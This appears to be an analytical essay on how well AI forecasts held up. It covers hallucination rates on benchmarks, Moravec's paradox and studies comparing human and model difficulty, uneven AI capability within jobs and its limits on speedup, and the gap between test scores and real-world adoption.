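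In fall 2026, the hallucination rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Astra's 59% rate is the proportion of questions it answered wrongly out of those it did not get right, which is different from the proportion of all its answers that are false. Carbon, for example, would get 580 out of 1,000 questions right and answer 11% of the other 420 wrongly, which is about 46 questions. That is 4.6% of all the questions, or about 7% of those it answered rightly or wrongly.

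The next table shows the same calculation for all four models. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 comes from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The 68% accuracy for GPT-6.2 Astra is an assumption. Artificial Analysis' announcement ranks Astra second on accuracy without giving its score, so the table uses the score of an earlier leader, Claude Fable 5.1.

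| Model | Right, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68% (assumed) | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The models with low rates also answered fewer questions. Argon gave a clearly right or wrong answer to about half of them, Carbon to 63% and Opus to 83%. For every 100 questions, Opus got about 7 more right than Carbon and 13 more wrong. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Opus, but otherwise Carbon would be better.

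A model's hallucination rate can fall without its coverage falling, though. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy rose by 4 points to 63%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Google's improvement did come with a drop in accuracy, to 5 points below the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

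The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Argon's fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. Companies' own figures can be very different from these. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed.

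### Summaries, news and professional work

Models hallucinate much less when they are given the relevant document, because they don't need to recall rare facts. Vectara, a search software company, tests how faithfully models summarise a given text. In October 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on this test, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. The best model, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had 0.6%.

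AI assistants did far worse on questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union found that they misrepresented news content in 45% of its test cases, as the blog Mr Branding (2025) reports. This result can't be compared directly with Vectara's, because misrepresentation includes selective quotation and crediting the wrong source as well as invented facts. But assistants can also fail to find the right sources, a step that Vectara's test leaves out.

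Kalai and colleagues accept that letting a model search reduces hallucinations, but point out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. A model can also misread what it finds.

False citations could still get through professional review after Altman's deadline. In September 2025, a corrected version of a report for the Australian government replaced the one from July. According to a note quoted by Willison (2025), who files the episode under AI hallucinations, the new version fixed errors in citations and in the summary of a court case, but the findings and recommendations did not change. One report can't show how common such errors are.

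### Whether the forecasts were right

Suleyman's public forecast was wrong. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations persisted in the best systems and undermined trust. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience that November, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate on a difficult question than to answer it correctly.

It is harder to judge whether models met his private threshold of 20%. By the end of 2025, models that summarised a given document were far below it, but most models were probably above it on hard questions answered from memory. Even a year later, the result for Claude Opus 5.5 depends on how errors are counted, because it was wrong on about 17% of all questions but in about 21% of the answers it gave.

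Altman was wrong that people would stop talking about the problem, since OpenAI researchers published a paper on it three months after his later date. He may have been right that it would get much better, but there is little evidence for this. AA-Omniscience did not exist in 2023, and OpenAI's large improvement on it came in September 2026, more than a year late.

The sceptics were right that hallucinations would not disappear, but that was a safe forecast because it would hold even if errors became extremely rare. LeCun's stronger claim, that a solution requires abandoning models that write one token at a time, looks doubtful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from imitating text and would affect other designs too, and that a model of any design can avoid them by declining to answer. Bender's prediction about obscure errors has held up better. It fits the finding that models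 rarely get frequently mentioned facts wrong, and it implies that the remaining errors are the ones readers are least able to catch.

These forecasts overestimated AI, but they don't fit the asymmetry well. They were about a model's ability to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which a benchmark can measure without anyone deploying the model. They are closer to the Hypermind forecast for robust image accuracy, where forecasters also expected a known weakness to improve faster than it did.

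There is only weak evidence that forecasters in general expected hallucination to be eliminated, because the optimistic predictions came mostly from people with a commercial interest in AI. The one crowd forecast available is from a play-money market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, which put the chance at 8% in November 2025. By then the answer was almost certain, so the forecast doesn't show what the market's users had expected in 2023.

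The optimists may have assumed that models would make up less as they learned more. GPT-5.6 Sol is a counterexample. It answered 59% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, more than Argon did, but on 92% of the rest it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Getting a model to decline is a separate goal from teaching it facts. Most benchmarks, including MATH and SWE-bench, which Kalai and colleagues examined, give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so efforts to raise scores on them may have slowed progress on hallucination.

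## Moravec's paradox and human judgments of difficulty

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry about four years before a program could write a good history essay, but the essay came first. They may have judged each task by how hard people find it. Moravec's paradox, the best-known argument against judging tasks this way, is nearly 40 years old.

### Why seeing and moving seem easy

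In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's paradox came from experience in laboratories. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers connected cameras and robot arms to similar computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

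Moravec explains the paradox through evolution. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made their brains very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. They don't notice because they can compare themselves only with each other. Everyone can cross a room without thinking, so people overlook how much work the brain is doing.

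Moravec tried to measure that work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10 trillion instructions a second. He thought the computers of 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about as good at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

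Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had made a similar argument in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). A calculus program written in 1961 got an A on a university exam using about 100 facts. A program that could stack toy blocks and put them in boxes came about nine years later and needed roughly 1,000 pieces of knowledge, of more varied kinds. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky writes that his block-building robot had to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building, which people regard as common sense. He concluded that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

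### What Moravec predicted

Moravec's paradox supports two different rules for forecasters. The weaker rule is that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how soon a machine will be able to do it. The stronger rule is that the order is reversed, so machines will be able to do the tasks people find hard before the tasks people find easy.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooding as computers improve. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks, which he expected to flood within 50 years.

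His forecasts for robots were still much too early. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought that some would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and weed lawns. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. In mid-2026 Rodney Brooks still knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot that could carry a parcel through a front door. Moravec did better with two narrower forecasts. Small robot vacuum cleaners soon became common, and robots now practise tasks in simulation, as he had predicted they would in the 2020s.

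Moravec overestimated progress in robot movement even though he was one of the people most aware that movement is hard for machines. His paradox gives the order in which machines should gain abilities but no dates, and he took his dates from the falling price of computing. His forecast of that price was good. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, notes that Virginia Tech had already built one for about $6 million.

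Moravec wrongly thought that useful robots would follow once computers were fast enough. In 1999 he wrote that a billion instructions a second, about the brainpower of a guppy, would be enough to guide robots reliably through unfamiliar places. He also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skills when they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that one H100, a chip widely used for AI, has about as much raw processing power as a brain. Robots still can't do most housework, so they must also have lacked good enough learning methods, data or bodies.

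### Exceptions and selected examples

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, uses the paradox to explain why people expect too much of AI. She describes their mistake as believing that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". One of her examples is the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, either then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. She also objects to DeepMind's description of Go as one of the most challenging domains, and cites Gary Marcus's reply that charades is far harder for a machine.

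Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines. ChatGPT, released about a year and a half later, could not play charades, but it could converse on almost any subject, which most people do with little effort. Moravec had placed social interaction, of which conversation is a large part, alongside movement among the abilities machines would take longest to match.

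Image recognition is another exception. Machines became much better at naming the objects in photographs around 2012, several years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although vision was one of Moravec's main examples of a hard problem. Defenders of the paradox can reply that this improvement still came about 50 years after the calculus program, and that language, as Erdil points out, is a recent skill in evolutionary terms. These replies save part of the theory but make it less useful. A forecaster in 2010 could not have used it to tell that vision was about to improve rapidly and household robots were not.

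The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more basic objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true only because AI researchers ignore most tasks. He says researchers aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, or in tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts. They talk instead about the tasks on which people and machines differ.

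This selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist across all tasks. Suppose that of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400, human difficulty is uncorrelated with machine difficulty. But if researchers discuss only the 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task that is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, so the correlation is perfectly negative.

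Narayanan is right that this undermines the paradox as a general law. It matters less for forecasting, because the people who write forecasting questions also leave out tasks like playing tic-tac-toe and deciphering lost scripts. A rule that holds only for tasks AI researchers find interesting could still be useful if forecasters have to judge those same tasks.

The rule has had some success. In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering and some kinds of art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. That ordering looks right so far. But OpenAI had announced large gains in mathematics and coding a week earlier, so a forecaster could have made a similar prediction from recent trends alone.

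Narayanan also doubts the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. He thinks AI reasons well only in closed domains with exact rules, such as chess, and that open-ended domains, such as scientific research, remain unsolved. AI's solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026 don't clearly refute him, because mathematics, though very hard for people, has exact rules, and software can check a formal proof.

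### Comparing people and models question by question

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by giving people and models the same questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, did this with 32 language models released up to 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong.

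Models made more errors on the questions people found harder, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple reading of the paradox. But they did not become reliable on the easy ones. A model might add 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail to add 3,913 and 92. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

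These models are now very old, but later studies also find that people and models partly agree on what is hard:

- *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used questions about the best explanation for a set of facts.
- *FriendBench* (2026) asked whether two people in a conversation already knew each other.
- *HUME* (2025) covered tasks such as sorting and comparing texts in several languages.
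- *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used deliberately confusing computer code.
- *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared models with medical students.
- *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested analogies between short stories.

| Subject | Number compared | Correlation between human and model accuracy |
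|---|---|---|
| Best explanations | 160 questions | 0.67 |
| Whether speakers know each other | Not given here | 0.56 from audio, 0.34 from video, 0.20 from text |
| Sorting and comparing texts | 19 pairs of task and language | 0.52 |
| Confusing code | Not given here | 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models, near 0 for others |
| German medical exams | 3,227 and 3,244 questions | 0.32 and 0.33 |
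| Story analogies | 18 questions | 0.53 for the smallest model, not significant for the rest |

A correlation of 0.33 is weak, since it means human difficulty accounts for only about 11% of the variation in model performance, compared with about 45% for a correlation of 0.67. Some of the low figures may understate the agreement. In *FriendBench*, models guessed "strangers" too often, and analyzing friends and strangers separately raised the correlation for text from 0.20 to 0.61.

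A strong model can also do well on questions that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human answers were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an older open model, solved 47% of the puzzles with three correct human answers and 18% of those with none. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles with no correct human answers.

Models also fail at some tasks that most people find easy. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed them 98% of the time. This may be because both words have doubled consonants and language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people.

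These results don't refute the paradox, because nearly all the studies compare questions within one kind of task. Long sums are harder than short ones for both people and computers, but computers are far better than people at sums of either length. A forecaster can therefore use how hard people find mathematics problems to guess which ones AI will solve first, but not to guess whether AI will do mathematics before it can fold laundry.

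### Puzzles meant to be easy for people

The ARC-AGI tests consist of visual puzzles meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the first version, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scores stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024.

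The later versions did not stay difficult for as long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. The third version appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human standard. If the standard is 10 actions and an AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the standard scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the AI failed to finish.

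The standard test software was partly responsible for an apparent example of Moravec's paradox in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The software did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense it as it grew long. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

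Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard software, which let the model carry notes forward (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It reached 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's system (EconoTimes, 2026). Anyone who expected these games to stay hard for AI because people find them easy would have been wrong within about six months. But the games take place on a screen, so the scores are only weak evidence of progress in the physical skills that Moravec had in mind.

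### Other ways to predict what machines will find hard

Forecasters can predict AI progress from factors other than how hard people find a task. Erdil stresses the amount of training data, and Narayanan suggests that AI improves fastest where a computer can easily check its answers. The history of games suggests that having a simulator matters, and METR's time horizons are based on how long a task takes a person.

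The table applies these four predictors to five tasks from earlier forecasts. "Fails" means the predictor would have pushed a forecast in the wrong direction. The entries are rough judgments, and the tasks are as hand-picked as the ones Narayanan criticizes.

| Task | Compared with forecasts | Training data | Automatic checking | Simulator | Length for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players | Sooner | Plentiful, from self-play | Easy | Exact | Hours: fails |
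| Answer questions with no settled answer | Sooner | Plentiful | Hard: fails | None: fails | Minutes |
| Solve a famous open mathematics problem | Sooner | Scarce: fails | Easy for formal proofs | A proof checker can serve as one | Years: fails |
| Drive a taxi in a city | Later | Plentiful: fails | Partial | Good for common situations: fails | Minutes: fails |
| Fold laundry | Later | Scarce | Difficult | Poor for cloth | Under a minute: fails |

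Task length does worst, failing on four of the five. It works better within a single field such as software, where longer tasks are generally harder for AI. Like human difficulty, length seems to help compare similar tasks, but not tasks as different as writing code and folding a shirt.

The availability of automatic checking is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI in only one case, open-ended questions. Models learned to answer those largely by imitating human text, which did not require a computer to judge the answers. The amount of data is a poor guide for driving, because the total number of miles matters less than how many rare situations they include. It is also a poor guide for open mathematics problems, which have no existing solutions to learn from, though models can still learn from solved problems and check their own attempts.

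Erdil offers another predictor, the gap in ability between typical people and the best after the same training. Evolution tends to make everyone good at the skills it has refined most, so a large gap suggests that evolution has hardly refined the skill and that machines can overtake people at it sooner. This fits mathematics, where he thinks some people could easily be ten times as productive as others. It fails for recognising a cat in a photograph, which almost everyone does well and machines also learned fairly early.

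None of these predictors would have given the date of the breakthrough in image recognition. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They still lacked the computing power of graphics chips, so Moravec was right to watch the hardware in the case of vision.

### Language models in robot bodies

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Moravec's robots of the early 1970s struggled to pick up blocks, so a language model controlling a simulated humanoid at all seems to suggest that the paradox is weakening.

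The test is weak evidence of that. If the 100 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 71%. Attempts at the same task probably tend to have similar results, which would widen the range. In the extreme case, where every attempt at a task has the same result, the test amounts to about six successes in ten, and the range is 26% to 88%. A simulated robot also avoids worn motors, bad camera images and objects that behave unexpectedly.

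Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. The language model then decides what to do, while the controller handles the balance and coordination whose difficulty Moravec thought people underestimated. Success would show that a language model can direct a robot's movement, but not that it has learned to control the joints itself.

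Anthropic reports that newer models are much better at adjusting their plans and turning what they see into suitable actions, so the gap seems to be narrowing. But *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models still respond slowly between commands and may be less reliable than established robot systems. A delay of a few seconds that would be harmless in a mathematical proof is too long for a robot that is losing its balance.

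Specialised robot models have produced a clearer surprise. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of everyday challenges, including spreading peanut butter, using a key and turning socks inside out. He expected some to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence, a robotics AI company, then trained its model on the tasks and demonstrated solutions to several of the hardest. Its robots relied on cameras and had no force sensors. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

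The forecaster knew how hard everyday tasks are for robots and underestimated their progress. The robots learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person controlled them remotely. With this training, the number of demonstrations people can record may be a better guide to which chores robots learn next than how easy the chores feel.

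## Uneven capability within a single job

Most jobs combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly, so a forecast about a job can be wrong even if the forecaster is right about most of its tasks. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally difficult to people fall on different sides of the boundary between what AI can and can't do.

### An experiment with 758 consultants

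The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), which studied 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on how to use it.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. According to the 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. Graders scored their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, 32% higher than the other group's 4.4. The investor Tom Tunguz quoted a 40% gain in scores from the original working paper.

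The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details when a consultant simply pasted in all the material.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence score |
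|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and short course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, using AI lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. The paper's abstract says that AI users were 19% less likely to be correct, but a fall from 84.5% to about 65% is a relative drop of 23%. AI users' recommendations scored higher for coherence, so a manager might have found the wrong answers more convincing. The course seems to have made the consultants less accurate, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

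The experiment shows that GPT-4 made results worse on a task from ordinary consulting work, but not how common such tasks were. The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, and one of them, Ethan Mollick, wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that finding one was hard.

The result is also specific to GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that any finding that AI can't do something should be retested on each new model. For a forecaster in 2026, the experiment is still evidence that AI's abilities can be uneven within a job, but it doesn't show that AI still fails at this kind of business case.

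Findings differ on who benefits most from AI. The weaker BCG consultants gained more than the stronger ones on the shoe tasks. The journal version cites a study of law exams in which AI helped the weakest students and lowered the scores of the strongest. It also cites a study of small businesses in Kenya in which weaker owners did worse when they followed AI advice.

### Errors in both directions

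In 2024, the best models answered about half the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The policy researcher Helen Toner used this example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* to show how confusing uneven capability can be.

Within about two years, AI was solving open problems in research mathematics, which a forecaster who saw only the line test might have expected to take decades. But AI still has not taken over the whole of a scientist's job, as a forecaster who saw only the GPQA score might have expected it to do soon.

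Either inference would be reasonable about a person, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can answer PhD-level physics questions can almost certainly count crossing lines. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn of both errors in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. People who see a model's best results may overestimate its general ability, while forecasters who track only its general ability may be surprised when it becomes very good at one thing.

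Companies publicise their best results and users share the silliest failures, which probably makes forecasters' overestimates and underestimates worse. Suppose a job has ten equally common tasks, and an AI succeeds 95% of the time on eight of them and 10% of the time on the other two. A forecaster who sees a demonstration of one of the eight might conclude that the AI can nearly do the job, while one who sees a failure on one of the other two might conclude that it is useless.

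Users also can't easily tell from the average success rate of 78% which tasks to keep for themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

The same problem appeared in a whole job when Anthropic, as an experiment, had its model Claude run a small shop for its employees. Toner was impressed that Claude could choose the stock, set prices and talk to customers at all. But when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said only that it would consider the offer. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost, and a shop that sells below cost will go out of business even if its stock is well chosen.

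### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

AI can speed up a job a great deal without doing all of it, but the tasks it can't do limit the gain. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. Those 36 hours shrink to 3.6 and the other four stay the same, so the job now takes 7.6 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the four hours would remain, so the job could never go more than ten times faster.

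If AI speeds up tasks that took a share p of a job's original time by a factor of s, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which depends only on the share of the job that AI doesn't speed up.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | Limit |
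|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | None |

Uneven capability could help explain why the same forecaster might underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effect on jobs. If AI can speed up only half of a job, going from ten to 100 times faster on that half barely changes the total time. A forecaster could miss that improvement and still overestimate how much the job would change.

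The table also shows how forecasts about jobs could be too low. If AI is 100 times faster at everything it can do, raising the share of a job it can do from 99% to 100% doubles the overall speed. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. Fixing it can make many other abilities useful at once, so a forecast that extended the earlier, slower trend would be too low.

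Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If the person in the 40-hour example spends four hours checking, the job takes 11.6 hours and gets done only 3.4 times as fast.

These figures hold only if the remaining tasks stay the same, but an employer can often change those tasks. Suppose two of the four remaining hours go on progress meetings, which nobody needs once the job takes a day instead of a week. Without the meetings, the job takes 5.6 hours, which is 7.1 times faster than it was originally, and the limit on the speedup rises from 10 times to 20 times.

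Employers can also divide the work differently. If the AI can work unattended, one person could do the four hours that need a human on one project while the AI works on others, so each project would take four hours of human time instead of 7.6. A firm might also use the time saved to produce more, such as ten designs for a client instead of one, and a measure of time per job would not capture that benefit.

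Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that employers have a strong incentive to redesign jobs, because they defined today's jobs before AI existed. They can split jobs into cleaner parts and build new sequences of tasks in which AI is good at every step. If employers do this quickly, a forecast based on today's job descriptions will underestimate AI's effect.

Some tasks are hard to drop, though. Mollick notes that drug development depends on clinical trials and regulatory approval, which take time however fast AI finds new drugs. BCG argued in 2026 that AI had made extraordinary progress at writing code but could not take over decisions about a software system's overall design or be accountable for the result. Engineers moved towards those parts of the job, and their employment kept rising. Someone who correctly predicted in 2023 how well AI would write code could therefore still have been wrong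 about how many programmers companies would employ.

### Whether the frontier is getting smoother

If AI's weak spots are disappearing, forecasts based on its best results will become more accurate for whole jobs. Toner argues that AI may stay very uneven, for several reasons:

- Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Nobody has a quick way to check a business strategy or a plan for a child's summer.
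- A programmer can give a model all the code for a project as text. A university finance officer relies on awkward software, outdated guidance and knowing which colleague to call.
- Scientists can use AI without anyone trying to sabotage it, but companies that serve the public and armed forces have to expect people who will try to trick it.
- Many jobs that seem purely mental include some physical work, such as an event planner's visit to a venue.

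Her argument is about the order in which AI gains abilities and the time between them. She does not claim that these obstacles are permanent, and she accepts that AI could eventually be better than people at most or all tasks.

People who disagree with Toner think that general progress will fill the gaps in AI's abilities. Some expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person working from home can do, without employers having to reorganise anything. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner's main example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, then continues the line up to an automated AI researcher. A single line can't show that a model may outperform a professor in one subject but do worse than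 a child in another.

The year after Toner's talk mostly fit her view. AI advanced fastest in mathematics and code, where computers can check the work, while the newest models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a year is too short to refute the other side, because AI had not yet automated AI research.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the unevenness to last and propose a way to measure it. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average, with a cap such as three in either direction. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these scores across tasks. A model with the same score relative to people on every task has an index of 0.

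They illustrate the method with two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the first version of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks smoother, but with only two tests the index is half the gap between a model's two scores. The tests also have maximum scores. The mathematics test has 15 questions, and the average competitor gets 6.24 right with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the highest possible standardized score is +2.50. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that limit, so the index could fall as its visual scores rose even if its mathematical ability was improving just as fast. Morris and colleagues present the calculation only as an example and leave measurement across many tasks to later research.

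*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence, from tests of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from a US government list of job tasks. People with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

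Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most types of job. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which AI suddenly goes from failing at a group of tasks to doing them well. Task length mattered less than in METR's software tests. When the success rate was 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered it by about 7 percentage points, while the curve fitted to METR's data implies a fall of about 26 points.

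Improvement across all tasks does not necessarily make AI's capabilities more even. Across all the models, success ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the written parts of installation and repair work. If both rates rose by two units of log-odds, they would reach 88% and 94%, and the gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to 6. But the models would then fail at legal tasks about twice as often as at repair tasks, up from 1.6 times as often. Whether their capabilities had become more even would depend on which measure matters for the job.

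The study also left out most of the areas where Toner expects AI to lag. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which AI was likely to save time, excluded purely physical work and put all the necessary information in the prompt. The results therefore show that AI was improving broadly at self-contained written work, but not whether it was getting better at tasks such as finding the right colleague to call.

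## Benchmark scores compared with effects on work and the economy

Mertens and colleagues put everything the models needed into the prompt, which people at work rarely do. Some writers think this difference between tests and real work explains the forecasting record better than the difference between mental and physical tasks (Moravec's paradox). In their view, test scores rose faster than expected while practical effects came more slowly, and robots arrived later than forecast mainly because they have to work outside a test. This would also explain why AI office workers arrived later than forecast, which Moravec's paradox does not.

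In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They expect adoption to be slow even when methods improve quickly. A model that passes the bar exam knows a lot of law, for instance, but most of a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rearranged their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

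Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar contrast between impressive and useful models, but he attributes most of the gap to the models' limitations. He argues that people become useful in a job by learning from months of feedback, while a model starts each task without that experience. He doubts that slow adoption is the main obstacle, because a model as capable as a good employee would be easier to bring into a company than a person. For example, it could read all of the company's files within minutes.

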